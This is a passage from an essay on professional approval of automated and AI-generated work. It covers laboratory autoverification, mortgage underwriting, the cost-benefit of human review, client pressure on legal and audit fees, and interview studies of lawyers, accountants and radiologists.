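A hospital laboratory may measure potassium, sodium and blood sugar in thousands of samples a day. Laboratory staff used to look at each result before releasing it. Under autoverification, software applies a set of rules instead, and may check whether the analyser reported a fault, whether the value is physically plausible and whether it has changed sharply since the patient's last test. A rule can also hold any result from a damaged sample, because blood cells that burst in the tube can make a potassium reading falsely high. Results that pass go straight to the doctor, and laboratory staff examine the rest.

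The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 make a named director responsible for each US laboratory. For complex testing, the director must normally be a physician or a scientist with a doctorate. The director has to specify when a person must review results before they go out. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many laboratories, also expects the director to approve automatic release in writing and the laboratory to test the release rules. If the government revokes a laboratory's certificate, the law can bar its director from running another for two years.

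This arrangement is system-level approval, and it does fairly well on the four tests of accountable oversight. The director never sees the individual potassium result but is qualified to judge the rules, can refuse to adopt them, is easy to identify and has something to lose.

Laboratories extended automatic release gradually. Krasowski and colleagues (2014) described a university hospital's chemistry laboratory that raised the share of results released automatically from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years, adding rules as it went. Such figures measure how much work the software took over but not how many wrong results reached patients, which is harder to count because nobody re-examines most of the results that pass.

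Laboratory staff seem to have put up little organised resistance. They still checked the difficult results, and many laboratories were short of staff. Laboratories also kept the savings, since insurers generally pay for a test whether or not a person checked the result.

### Mortgages and appraisals

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from American lenders, introduced automated underwriting systems in the mid-1990s. Before then, the lender's underwriter judged an applicant's income, debts and credit record against the agencies' written guidelines. Now the lender enters the same information into the agency's software, which estimates the risk and indicates whether the agency would buy the loan. A human underwriter can still review applications that the software does not clear.

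The lender remains the legal decision-maker. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to give a rejected applicant the reasons, even if the decision was based on a score the lender did not design. In practice the agency has much of the authority, because many lenders do not want to keep a loan they cannot sell.

Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) found that Freddie Mac's software predicted default more accurately than human underwriters and approved more applicants, including more from underserved groups. Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, and the loans dated from a period of fairly low defaults. In 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost so much money that the government took control of them. Their losses had many causes, but a system that ranks applicants well in good years can still underestimate how many will default in a bad one.

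Property appraisers had firmer legal protection than loan officers. A 1989 law required licensed or certified appraisers for many mortgages, but banking regulators exempted loans that qualified for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. From about 2017, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used this exemption to waive appraisals widely when their own data supported a home's price. Appraisers' organisations warned that lenders would lose an independent check on prices. Without an appraisal, borrowers saved several hundred dollars and some waiting time.

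Appraisers were a weaker check on home prices than they seemed. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found that more than 90% of appraisals for home purchases matched or exceeded the price the buyer had already agreed to pay. An appraiser who nearly always confirms the price provides little protection, although the few low valuations may matter a great deal to those buyers. When the agency waives the appraisal, it generally accepts the risk that the value is wrong, so the organisation that approves the valuation also loses money if it is mistaken.

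### What decided the outcome?

| Machine | Who approved before | Who approved afterwards | Who gained from the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sedasys | Anaesthetist, for propofol | Gastroenterologist's team, with an anaesthesia professional on site | Mostly the insurer, while the hospital paid |
| Electrocardiogram software | Physician | Physician | The physician, who got a draft and kept the fee |
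| Automatic release of laboratory results | Laboratory staff, result by result | Laboratory director, through rules | The laboratory |
| Automated underwriting and appraisal waivers | Loan officers, underwriters and appraisers | Lenders and mortgage agencies, through software | Lenders, agencies and borrowers |

Four cases are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, and these four are all American and were chosen because they ended differently. Adding the eye-screening device that the FDA authorised in 2018 to work without a specialist reading the images would change the pattern. The explanations also overlap, because a strong profession can win a favourable payment rule. But one case can count against an explanation meant to cover them all.

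Accuracy alone does not explain who kept the final say. Electrocardiogram programs have improved considerably since 1991, and physicians still confirm the readings. Sedasys did better than the older drugs on blood oxygen but failed commercially. Accuracy mattered more to the regulator than to the buyers. The FDA cited the episodes of deep sedation as its reason for requiring an anaesthetist nearby.

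The strength of the profession fits these outcomes better, though it is easy to call a profession strong after it has won. Anaesthetists could not keep Sedasys off the market, but the restrictions on it left them with most of the work. Appraisers had a legally recognised licence but still lost work, because the regulators' exemption covered the loans that mattered most. Laboratory directors, many of them pathologists, kept control of the standards while their staff gave up the routine checking, an arrangement Abbott called intellectual control.

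The payment rule has the best evidence, because researchers could observe the same task under two systems. *Endoscopist-Directed Sedation Rarely Fails* (2021) reports that anaesthesia providers sedated more than 50% of patients for these procedures where insurers paid a fee for each service. The figure was 4.1% between 2009 and 2013 in the Veterans Health Administration, a public system for former soldiers that uses billing codes mainly to record workload. The lower rate did not appear to harm patients, since standard sedation failed in only 313 of 302,247 procedures. Staffing may explain part of the gap, because more than half of the standard-sedation procedures in the original sample took place at veterans' facilities that could not offer an anaesthesia provider.

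Payment also explains the other cases if we consider who keeps the savings. Laboratories and lenders bought software that cut their own costs, while the savings from Sedasys went to someone other than the hospitals that had to buy it.

The harm an error can do does not fully explain who kept the final say. Too much propofol can kill within minutes, but so can a wrong potassium result, and laboratories release potassium results automatically. The laboratory's software can hold a doubtful result for a person to review, and the mortgage agency's software can send a doubtful loan to an underwriter. But when a sedated patient stops breathing, someone has to act immediately, so the FDA wanted a person with the right training in the building.

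Even there, the person need not be an anaesthetist if others have learned to do the job. *Impact of Non‐Anesthesiologist‐Administered Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Endoscopy in the Healthcare System* compared patients at an Italian hospital who received propofol from anaesthetists with similar patients who received it from other staff. Complications occurred in 3.5% of colonoscopies when anaesthetists gave the drug and 1.8% when other staff did, a difference that could be due to chance. Anaesthetists sedated only 257 of the 2,748 colonoscopy patients, too few to rule out a difference in rare emergencies, which are the reason for having an anaesthetist present.

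## How does competition change who approves?

Payment rules explain much about who kept the final say over earlier machines, and they matter for AI too. But AI has also made it cost very little to draft a contract or X-ray report, so firms that compete on price look for savings in the time professionals spend approving the drafts.

### Review becomes the main cost

Suppose a solicitor takes three hours to draft a lease and half an hour to check it, so checking is a seventh of the work. Once an AI system drafts the lease in a minute, checking is nearly all of the work, and any further saving has to come from checking.

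Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory on this imbalance in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data accumulate, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. Some tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and companies can profit from releasing that work unchecked while other people bear much of the risk. The theory would also explain why chatbots, images and code snippets caught on first, since a person can check them in seconds. Its gloomier conclusions depend on AI being a poor substitute for human checkers. Catalini and colleagues argue that it is, because two AI systems may miss the same errors.

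Software companies met the problem early, and because programmers need no licence, the companies can let anyone approve code. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), companies often budget for licences for AI tools before they budget for people to check the code, so work backs up at review instead. The paper predicts that companies will automate the low-risk checks and save human attention for risky changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that even conscientious people will review superficially when the consequences of missing a defect feel remote.

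### When does a review pay for itself?

A firm that cares only about money will review each case if:

share of the harm the firm bears × AI's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × harm per error > cost of the review

In an invented example, the AI makes a mistake in 1% of cases, the reviewer catches half the mistakes, each mistake does $5,000 of harm and a review costs $10. If the firm bears all the harm, a review saves it $25 on average, so it pays for the review. The review could stop in two quite different ways.

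| | Firm bears all the harm, 1% error rate | Firm bears a fifth of the harm, 1% error rate | Firm bears all the harm, 0.2% error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of a review to the firm | $25 | $5 | $5 |
| Benefit of a review to everyone | $25 | $25 | $5 |
| Cost of a review | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Does the firm review? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the public better off with review? | Yes, by $15 | Yes, by $15 | No, by $5 |

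An AI with a 1% error rate makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases. Reviewers would catch 50 of them, preventing $250,000 of harm at a cost of $100,000. A firm that bears a fifth of the harm saves $100,000 by stopping review and pays $50,000 more for mistakes. Its clients and others bear the remaining $200,000 of harm.

The more accurate AI makes 20 mistakes in 10,000 cases. Reviewers would catch 10 of them, preventing $50,000 of harm, but would still cost $100,000. Ten clients are worse off without reviewers, though the firm pays for the damage. The 20 uncaught mistakes are still fewer than the 50 that reviewers miss when the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

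A firm that has stopped reviewing AI outputs and cut its costs looks the same to an outsider whether the AI's error rate is 1% or 0.2%. A regulator therefore needs to know the error rate and who bears the harm from mistakes before deciding whether to object. At a 1% error rate, the firm would resume reviewing if it bore more than 40% of the harm, but at 0.2%, requiring review of every case would waste money.

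Review can be worth its cost for the riskiest cases even when it isn't on average. If 16 of the accurate AI's 20 mistakes fall among the 1,000 riskiest cases, reviewing one of those cases prevents $40 of harm on average, well above the cost of the review. The firm also needs to check a sample of cases after it stops routine review, so that it can keep measuring the error rate. These estimates assume that reviewers catch half the errors, but measured rates vary, and hurried reviewers tend to catch fewer. A firm that has to provide a signature but gains little from the review behind it has an incentive to buy the quickest review.

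### Clients ask for the savings

Large companies have begun asking their law firms to share the savings from AI. Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report that Morgan Stanley and Citigroup told big law firms they wanted cheaper fee arrangements. Citigroup now asks firms bidding for its work to explain how much they save with AI. HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* reports that Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves them and expects to benefit. LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and to fees not based solely on hours worked.

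British clients are making similar demands. In Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026), Fiona Day of Lloyds Banking Group questions how clients can justify paying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do work that AI could do for far less. James Kachel, the top lawyer at the catering company Compass, says its legal spending on acquisitions has not fallen far enough, although its law firms have invested heavily in AI.

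Law firms' bills have not clearly fallen yet. More than 200 surveyed firms raised their rates by 9.6% in the first nine months of 2025, while revenue grew by 11.3%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025). That was before the banks' demands became public, but Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* also found it unclear whether any large corporate client was getting smaller bills.

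How a firm charges affects whether careful review earns money or loses it. In October 2026 the Law Society published advice on AI for solicitors in England and Wales. Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reports that solicitors who charge by the hour should not bill for the time a task would have taken without AI. If the client's terms allow it, they may bill for time spent operating the system, reviewing and correcting its output, and applying their own judgement. An hourly firm therefore loses drafting income but can still charge for a thorough check. Under a fixed fee, extra checking reduces the firm's profit.

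Clients who push for fixed fees may be weakening the review they rely on. Day thinks prices could eventually depend on risk or outcomes instead. That would help, because a firm that earns less when its advice goes wrong bears more of the harm. The ACT Law Society, which represents lawyers in the Australian Capital Territory, is stricter about billing than its English counterpart. It says time spent verifying or correcting AI output should not lead to unreasonable costs for the client, and it advises lawyers to use AI mainly for low-risk tasks that are easy to verify.

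Some clients bring the approval in-house. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes companies that increasingly do legal work themselves with their own lawyers and AI tools. An in-house lawyer who approves a bad contract harms their own employer, so the company has a stronger reason than an outside firm to pay for a proper review. But that lawyer may find it hard to refuse a contract that the chief executive wants signed.

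A client can also choose the AI system and leave responsibility with its lawyers. Law360's *Clients Are Driving The AI Revolution In Law Firms* describes a client that wanted the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell to use a particular generative AI tool for discovery, the exchange of documents before a trial.

In auditing, the best-documented demand for a share of AI savings came from an auditor. KPMG International, which coordinates the KPMG accounting firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI or risk losing the work, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025. KPMG also argued that its accounts were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well, so AI may explain only part of the cut. Average audit fees rose in all but one of the European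 countries in a November 2025 survey. The KPMG case shows that a client can use AI to bargain for a lower fee, but there is little sign so far that many have succeeded.

Audit clients have a particular reason to bargain, because they may not want to pay for checks that mainly protect other people. Investors and lenders also rely on the audit and may lose money if the auditor misses a false figure.

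### New firms bring a cheaper approver

US drugstore chains and supermarkets showed how a company can take work from a profession without challenging its licence. In the 2000s they opened small clinics for problems such as sore throats and earaches, usually staffed by nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and prescribe. *Out of the Box* (Sage, 2009) describes clinics that relied on written protocols and decision-support software, with physicians supervising by telephone. *Retail Clinics*, a guide to state regulation, counted more than 1,000 sites in 37 states.

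Roman Galperin studied the clinics in *Organizational Powers*, using newspaper articles, archives and interviews with people in the industry. Physicians and nurses had long disagreed about which medical tasks nurses should do. The chains took advantage of the dispute by hiring nurses already legally allowed to do physicians' tasks. When physicians called the clinics unsafe, the chains answered with arguments the nursing profession had developed for its own campaigns.

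Galperin also measured the tone of more than 1,600 newspaper articles. Coverage of the chains became more favourable as the clinics spread, but coverage of nurse practitioners did not. The companies had used the nurses' rights and arguments but received the public credit themselves. Newspaper coverage is weak evidence about the quality of care and only a rough measure of which group gained power.

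State rules on physician approval affected retail clinics' costs. *Scope-of-Practice Laws for Nurse Practitioners Limit Cost Savings* used insurance claims from 2004 to 2007 and found that the clinics saved less money where states restricted what nurse practitioners could do. The Empire Center, a think tank in New York, argues that requiring physicians to review patient charts raises operators' costs and discourages them from opening clinics. It judges the clinics' care to be at least as good as other providers' for the few conditions they treat. If so, much of the physicians' review may have cost more than it was worth. The Empire Center attributes much of the saving to cheap retail premises as well as cheaper staff.

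An AI company could follow the same route by hiring nurse practitioners or pharmacists to approve prescriptions that its system drafts. Every prescription would still carry a licensed practitioner's name, but the company would choose the software, write the protocol and decide how many drafts each person had to approve in an hour. Practitioners could judge each case and might lose their licence for an error, though their ability to refuse a draft would depend on their employer.

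Other newcomers have nobody approve their output. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT to write a contract for funeral services. A bar association can order an unlicensed person to stop writing contracts, but it is harder to say who wrote this one. Small companies are easier to stop. Allensworth describes a Tennessee programmer who sold software that recognised faces on security cameras. The state board for alarm installers decided he needed an installer's licence, and he lost months to the dispute while competitors caught up.

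### Payers choose which reviews to fund

Payers can make one kind of review routine and another rare by deciding what to reimburse. In 2001 Medicare began paying for software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, radiologists received $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with the software. By 2010 they were using it for about 74% of American mammograms.

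The software helped less than Medicare's payments implied. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Other studies found that a second human reader caught more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back for further tests. Medicare still spent the $7 on the software, and did not stop paying extra for it until 2018.

England's Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for people who cannot afford them, has a rule that favours human review. In *Using Artificial Intelligence*, the agency tells solicitors to claim only for work they did, not for the time a task would have taken without AI. A solicitor who spends ten minutes producing a draft and an hour checking it can claim for the hour if that time was reasonable. If the agency paid a flat sum per document instead, the same solicitor would earn more by checking less.

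Some malpractice insurers favour human review too. According to Works in Progress, their policies cover only readings that a physician has reviewed.

### Shortages change the comparison

When there are too few professionals, clients may have to wait a long time for a reviewed output. In the example with a 1% error rate, an unreviewed output causes $50 of harm on average. A review costs $10 and halves the harm to $25, for a total of $35, so a prompt review is better than none. But if waiting months for a reviewer would cost the client $60 on average, using the unreviewed output is better than waiting.

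People who argue about AI approval often compare AI with different alternatives. A company selling an autonomous system will compare it with waiting in a queue for a professional, and a professional body will compare it with timely review by one. Both comparisons may be accurate, but timely review is realistic only if hospitals, law firms and governments are willing to train and hire enough people.

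American states have already loosened approval rules in response to shortages. CHIRblog, a health-policy blog, reported that legislatures worried about a lack of primary care physicians were increasingly willing to let nurse practitioners prescribe without a physician's sign-off. At the time, an association of medical colleges expected a shortfall of 12,500 to 31,000 physicians by 2025. The states moved approval to a different licensed practitioner, which is a less drastic response to a shortage than releasing AI outputs that nobody has read.

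A shortage also makes the remaining approvers more expensive. Works in Progress reports that American radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, while vacancy rates in the field were at record highs. Scarcity gives radiologists bargaining power now, but it also means hospitals and vendors would gain more by finding a way to work without their signature.

### Selling a professional's assurance

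Firms can also compete by promising that a competent person is responsible for the work. The clients who complained about fees in Legal Futures said they would still pay for excellent specialist advice, and Kachel called judgement "the differentiator". Grant Thornton defended its prices by saying good audits rely heavily on expert human judgement. Catalini and colleagues expect this to become the general pattern, with companies making their money by checking AI's work and insuring the result.

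Clients may have trouble recognising good judgement, however. A firm whose staff could catch the AI's mistakes and a firm whose staff could not may send out equally polished work. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, models how the more skilled firm could prove itself by accepting liability. The expected cost of a promise to pay for failures is:

chance that the client can prove the failure × AI's failure rate × chance that staff miss the failure × amount promised

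Suppose the AI fails in 10% of cases, clients can prove 70% of the failures that reach them, and a firm promises to pay $10,000 for each proven failure. The promise costs the firm an average of $140 per case if its staff catch 80% of failures, and $560 if they catch only 20%. If clients will pay $300 more for work that comes with the promise, the more skilled firm gains by making it and the less skilled firm would lose money by copying it. Clients can therefore use the promise to identify the more skilled firm, which they couldn't do from the work itself.

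The law limits how well a promised payment can signal a provider's skill. If the sum is too small to be worth suing over, any firm can offer it. If it is very large, the firm may be unable to pay, or a court may refuse to enforce it. Liability insurance also spoils the signal if it charges careless and careful providers the same. Bauer applied the model to five occupations and twelve combinations of country and contract type. In the model, providers across about three-quarters of the range of skill in private British audit could stand out this way, but none could in the National Health Service or the United States.

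Staff also have to keep the skill that the firm is selling. Bauer calculates that to stop their skill from declining, people must work through about 75% of cases themselves in audit and 92% in radiology, rather than approve the AI's output. The share rises as the AI improves, because Bauer assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. If checking a correct answer taught them half as much as dealing with a failure, the figure for radiology would drop to 67%. Even then, the department would lose much of the time AI could have saved, and it would need patients or insurers willing to pay for that.

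These figures depend on assumptions that may not hold. The model assumes that:

- clients can see the promise and draw the right conclusion about the firm's skill
- every failure costs a known amount
- the AI's abilities stay fixed
- a firm is fully liable unless its contract limits its liability

Bauer chose the numbers to match published research in direction and rough size rather than estimating them from data. The rate at which radiologists lose skill draws on a disputed study of colonoscopy. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and sells a book for practitioners based on this line of research.

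Actual contracts differ considerably from the model's predictions. Bauer cites a set of 16,140 business-software agreements signed between June 2025 and June 2026, of which 99% limited liability to a multiple of the customer's fees. Of those, 96% set the limit equal to the fees. Since nearly every vendor makes the same promise, customers cannot use it to judge which vendor is better. The limit also leaves vendors responsible for little of the harm. A hospital that paid $30,000 for software and lost $500,000 because of its errors could recover at most $30,000, or 6% of the loss.

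Bauer leaves professional discipline out of the calculations but thinks the threat of it could serve the same purpose as a financial promise. Some people want to license AI companies so that vendors face a similar threat.

Price pressure may also reduce the number of people who can give this assurance in future. The in-house lawyers in Legal Futures do not want to pay for juniors' routine work, but they accept that juniors have learned their judgement by doing it. Pia Sarma of News UK suggests lending young lawyers to clients to learn the business. That would teach them what a client needs from a contract, but they would also need practice finding its mistakes.

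## How have lawyers, accountants and radiologists defended their role?

Lawyers, accountants and radiologists have mostly defended their role by letting software take over routine work while insisting that judgement remains theirs. If that claim holds, they keep the authority to approve whatever the software produces, though clients, payers and new firms all have reasons to want cheaper approval, or none at all. The research on how they make the claim consists largely of interviews, most of them conducted before AI could draft a convincing contract or X-ray report.

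### Giving up the data work

The most detailed evidence comes from English accounting and law firms. In *How professionals adapt to artificial intelligence*, Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring studied mid-sized firms, with revenues of £25 million to £250 million, between 2018 and 2020. They read 876 articles and reports, nearly all from two trade magazines, held 34 scoping interviews, and then interviewed 51 people at firms with active AI projects. Accountants and lawyers reacted in much the same way, although the researchers had expected them to differ because accountants work mainly with numbers and lawyers with text.

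The firms used software for searching and sorting. In audits, junior accountants used to look for suspicious transactions in a spreadsheet of samples, but a program such as Inflo could go through every transaction a company had made. In law, a program called Kira picked out awkward clauses from piles of contracts that junior lawyers used to read.

Professionals first defended their role by giving up their claim to data gathering and initial analysis and restating their claim to judgement. One law firm's innovation manager said of the work that had gone to software, "it's basically admin, it's not being a lawyer". A managing partner said that AI products could summarise large amounts of data but "don't provide legal advice".

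Many lawyers saw the processes most suitable for automation as "absolutely fundamental to the business of being a lawyer", according to a 2018 Law Society report quoted in *Accommodating Machine Learning Algorithms in Professional Service Firms* (Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, 2024), a second article on what appears to be the same fieldwork. By the time of the interviews, the firms were classing as admin roughly the work that software could then do, so the line between admin and law would move as software improved.

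Lawyers kept the judgement for themselves by continuing to sign off on the work. Contract-review software returned a Word document with its corrections marked, and the lawyer's work shifted from putting the document together to what Faulconbridge and colleagues call "professional sign-off".

The split also made it harder to sign off well, because an auditor who receives a list of flagged transactions sees only what the software chose. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the auditor cannot know why the software chose them, or which others it nearly chose. Investors may still be better protected, because the software examines every transaction, while sampling leaves most of them unread.

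### New advice, new colleagues and new partners

Faulconbridge and colleagues found three further responses, which they call creating, negotiating and coalescing. They argue that each grew out of the ones before it.

Creating meant selling advice that the firms could not have offered without the software. With a complete set of transactions, accountants could see who processed which payments and when, and advise a client on running its accounts department. Lawyers could review all of a client's supplier contracts, some decades old. Few clients would have paid a lawyer to read them. One law firm analysed a client's past employment disputes and then charged for training the client's managers to avoid similar ones.

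Consultants had done some of this work before but had never managed to shut others out of it, and accountants and lawyers will have trouble doing so too. Nobody needs a licence to advise on how to run an accounts department, so the firms will keep this work only while clients want a professional's opinion of what the software found.

Accountants and lawyers could not run the software well themselves, so negotiating their role meant making room for technologists. One law firm had a team whose only job was to put documents into Kira and pass the results to the lawyers. The technologists rarely held practising certificates and were not directly responsible for the advice. Yet some began to attend client meetings, which one of them said would have been "unheard of" five years earlier.

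Coalescing went further by changing who could help run the firm. Some firms opened their partnerships to data scientists and operations managers. Where a firm's legal form ruled that out, a technologist could get a say in partners' decisions through a title such as Principal. Existing partners usually had to vote on such changes, and they usually agreed because they expected to gain.

Technologists and process managers could then question how professionals worked. One managing partner gave the example of asking a lawyer why they had departed from the firm's protocols in their last 30 cases. The lawyer still signs the advice, but someone who has to justify every departure from a protocol will find it harder to refuse what the protocol and the software produce. This response may therefore weaken practitioners' authority more than handing over the data work did.

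The group found that professionals cooperated, though earlier research had led them to expect resistance. In their 2024 article, they attribute this cooperation to the control professionals had over how the software entered their work. Partners in accounting and law firms own the business together and can block a change they dislike.

The people who described the new division of work as sensible had often drawn it up themselves. Of the 25 people interviewed in accounting firms in the second round, 11 were partners or directors, 10 worked in technology or operations, and only four were accountants below director level. The researchers heard little from the junior staff whose tasks the software took over, and they interviewed no clients.

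### Whom do law firms hire?

Job adverts show whom firms try to recruit, regardless of what their partners say in interviews. Sako and colleagues collected nearly 900,000 British and nearly 800,000 American legal-sector adverts from between 2014 and 2020, plus adverts for legal staff in other sectors, and recorded whether each asked for at least one digital skill.

They wanted to test whether protective professions keep new tasks to themselves more than connective ones do, and they predicted that where lawyers were more protective:

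- more adverts for lawyers and paralegals would ask for digital skills
- fewer adverts for non-legal staff would ask for them
- lawyers with digital skills would earn less of a premium, because the profession would not regard those skills as legal knowledge

They had no direct measure of how protective lawyers were, so they compared settings with different rules. Within Britain, they compared traditional law firms with "alternative business structures", which lawyers may own and manage with non-lawyers. They also compared Britain with the United States, where professional rules forbid lawyers to share fees or ownership with non-lawyers, and the legal sector with other employers of lawyers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often job adverts asked for digital skills in the more protective setting.

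| More protective setting | Lawyers | Paralegals and other legal staff | Non-legal staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Prediction* | *Higher* | *Higher* | *Lower* |
| Traditional firms, compared with alternative structures | −0.1 (could be chance) | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| United States, compared with Britain | +1.2 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| Legal sector, compared with other sectors | −2.1 | +0.8 | Not compared |

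The first prediction held for paralegals in all three comparisons, but for lawyers only in the comparison between countries. The second prediction failed because adverts for non-legal staff asked for digital skills more often in the settings that were supposed to be protective. A simple explanation for the American figures is that employers asked everyone for more digital skills. The differences are also small compared with the variation between firms, and the statistical models explain less than 2% of that variation.

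The pay data fit the theory better. Median advertised pay for solicitors at British law firms was £50,000 if the job required digital skills and £45,000 if it did not. In the American legal sector, the median was $66,560 for lawyers with digital skills and $90,224 for those without. When Sako and colleagues compared jobs within the same firms, lawyers' premium for digital skills was still about $5,200 lower in the United States than in Britain.

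They infer that the American profession places little value on digital skills, but the adverts may also have been for different kinds of work. The gap between American and British lawyers' adverts was 4.8 points for temporary jobs and 1.5 for permanent ones. Some of the American jobs may therefore have been short-term document review, which would pay less regardless of digital skills.

Recruitment data are also weak evidence of who signs off work. Sako and colleagues defined digital skills broadly enough to include an advert for a paralegal with computer literacy and basic internet skills. They think the adverts missing from their database are most likely to be for senior lawyers, including partners, so it contains the least information about the people who approve the most important work.

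The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that paralegals did more digital work in more protective settings, which Abbott would call subordination. Sako and colleagues think this could eventually hurt lawyers, because a profession that is slow to adopt technology stays expensive and loses clients. A connective profession might instead split, with "legal engineers" who need no licence forming their own occupation.

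### Radiologists disagree among themselves

Unlike law partners, hospital radiologists have no vote on what their employer buys, and they do not all want the same thing. For *The AI of the Beholder*, Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024) interviewed 40 people in radiology in England's National Health Service, many of them connected with breast screening. Sixteen were front-line staff, eight managed services and 16 were leaders, meaning academics who also practised or officers of professional bodies.

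Front-line staff saw AI as intruding on their work. One said that when the software highlighted an area they had not noticed, it was "in control of you". Another worried about training, because readers are told to read 5,000 mammograms a year to keep up their skills, and it was unclear where the other 2,500 would come from if a machine read half of them.

The same person imagined dismissing something the AI had flagged and later learning that the patient had cancer. Screening units use arbitration to settle disagreements between two human readers, but this reader did not know how it would work with software. Fear of being blamed for a missed cancer gives readers a reason to defer to the AI even when they disagree with it, so a formal right to reject its output may matter less than it appears.

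Managers, who were themselves health professionals, hoped AI would help them cope with staff shortages. One wanted a national directive that services "must deploy it" if it could deliver equal care, to stop local egos getting in the way. Leaders saw a chance to remake radiology as a data-based specialty and expand its scope, but they also wanted to protect their members' jobs.

The radiologists who would approve the AI's work were the most doubtful about it, while those with more influence over its adoption were more enthusiastic. A professional body that says radiologists welcome AI may therefore be reporting mainly its leaders' views.

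*How artificial intelligence is reshaping the autonomy and boundary work of radiologists* (Lombi and Rossero, 2023) draws on interviews in the second half of 2021 with 12 radiologists in Italy whose departments were testing or using AI. Most thought AI had left their autonomy intact. One said this was because his signature meant he took "full responsibility" before patients and judges, and he could never plead that the computer had told him what to write.

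His signature makes him answerable, but he would be just as answerable if he had copied the software's finding without looking at the image. He also said in the interview that AI could influence the final diagnosis. A colleague acknowledged that radiologists lose some autonomy when something else processes the data, but thought the loss worthwhile if it meant fewer errors.

The Italian radiologists were more worried about other doctors. A surgeon or lung specialist who can get a reading from software may not wait for the radiologist's report, and one radiologist had already warned a clinician against becoming a "DIY-radiologist".

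Radiologists had two answers to this threat. The first was that they are doctors who interpret an image in light of the patient's history. For example, software might label a chest X-ray abnormal when it is normal for someone who had lung surgery ten years ago. This argument is strong against software that sees only the image, but weaker if the software can also read the patient's records. The second answer was that radiologists would become the experts in using AI, which would set them apart from other clinicians. They already worked with computer scientists and statisticians, though on terms the radiologists set, and one radiologist ran a research group that included physicists and a mathematician.

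Galsgaard and Buch's *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices* offers some support for the second answer. It examines how radiologists and radiographers at two Danish hospitals worked with AI tools designed for single tasks. Staff learned when to trust, question or override the AI's suggestions, which is the skill an approver needs. To find out how often they were right to override the AI, a hospital would have to compare their decisions with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

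### Why interviews cannot settle who decides

Interviews are good evidence of the arguments professionals use to keep a task, and of their fears, which an employer's records would not show. The arguments matter in their own right because professions make much the same case to legislators and the public. But Scarbrough and colleagues warn against treating what interviewees told them as "true reality". They read the interviews as plausible stories that people constructed about an unfamiliar technology.

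Someone can believe they make the decision and still accept nearly everything the software suggests. The doctors who did not correct the computer's wrong electrocardiogram labels would probably have said they made the diagnosis themselves.

To find out who decides in a law firm, a researcher could compare the AI's drafts with the versions lawyers signed, measure how long each review took, and trace what happened after a lawyer rejected a draft. Finding that lawyers made few changes wouldn't prove much on its own, since the drafts might be good. The researcher would also need to include some drafts with known errors to see whether the lawyers caught them.

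Faulconbridge's group looked for firms that the press or their own websites described as advanced in using AI, and the Italian radiologists worked in departments that were already trying it. People in such workplaces have probably accepted AI more than most of their profession. Faulconbridge and colleagues acknowledge that firms with a different culture or leadership might resist AI.

### What generative AI changes

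The English interviews with accountants and lawyers ended in 2020, and the main article on them appeared in a journal issue only in 2025. The interviewees were defending the work of interpreting and advising. Faulconbridge and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that generative tools now appear able to take on this work, and that research lags behind the tools. They described professional firms as still experimenting before committing to everyday use.

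The managing partner's statement that AI products do not provide legal advice no longer accurately describes what software can write. The claim that lawyers provide judgement has held up better, since corporate clients still say they will pay for that judgement. But the partner who signed the trainee's note on limitation claimed the same role as the partners in the English study while doing little of the work.

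Generative tools also reduce the need for technologists as go-betweens. Lawyers needed a specialist team to get results from Kira, but they can question a chatbot in ordinary English. So can clients, and doctors who do not want to wait for the radiologist, which makes the Italian radiologists' fear of do-it-yourself diagnosis more realistic than it was in 2021. Faulconbridge and colleagues also cite studies of writing tasks in which less skilled people gained the most from generative tools. This will make expertise even harder for clients to recognise.

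The management scholar Ethan Mollick distinguishes between tasks people keep for themselves, tasks they delegate to AI and check carefully, and tasks they automate and do not check. The professionals in these studies gave up doing their data work themselves but expected to keep checking everything that mattered. Whether a task is still checked depends partly on the price of checking, which clients are trying to reduce, and partly on whether the law requires a licensed person to do it.

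## Where must a licensed practitioner still approve, and why?

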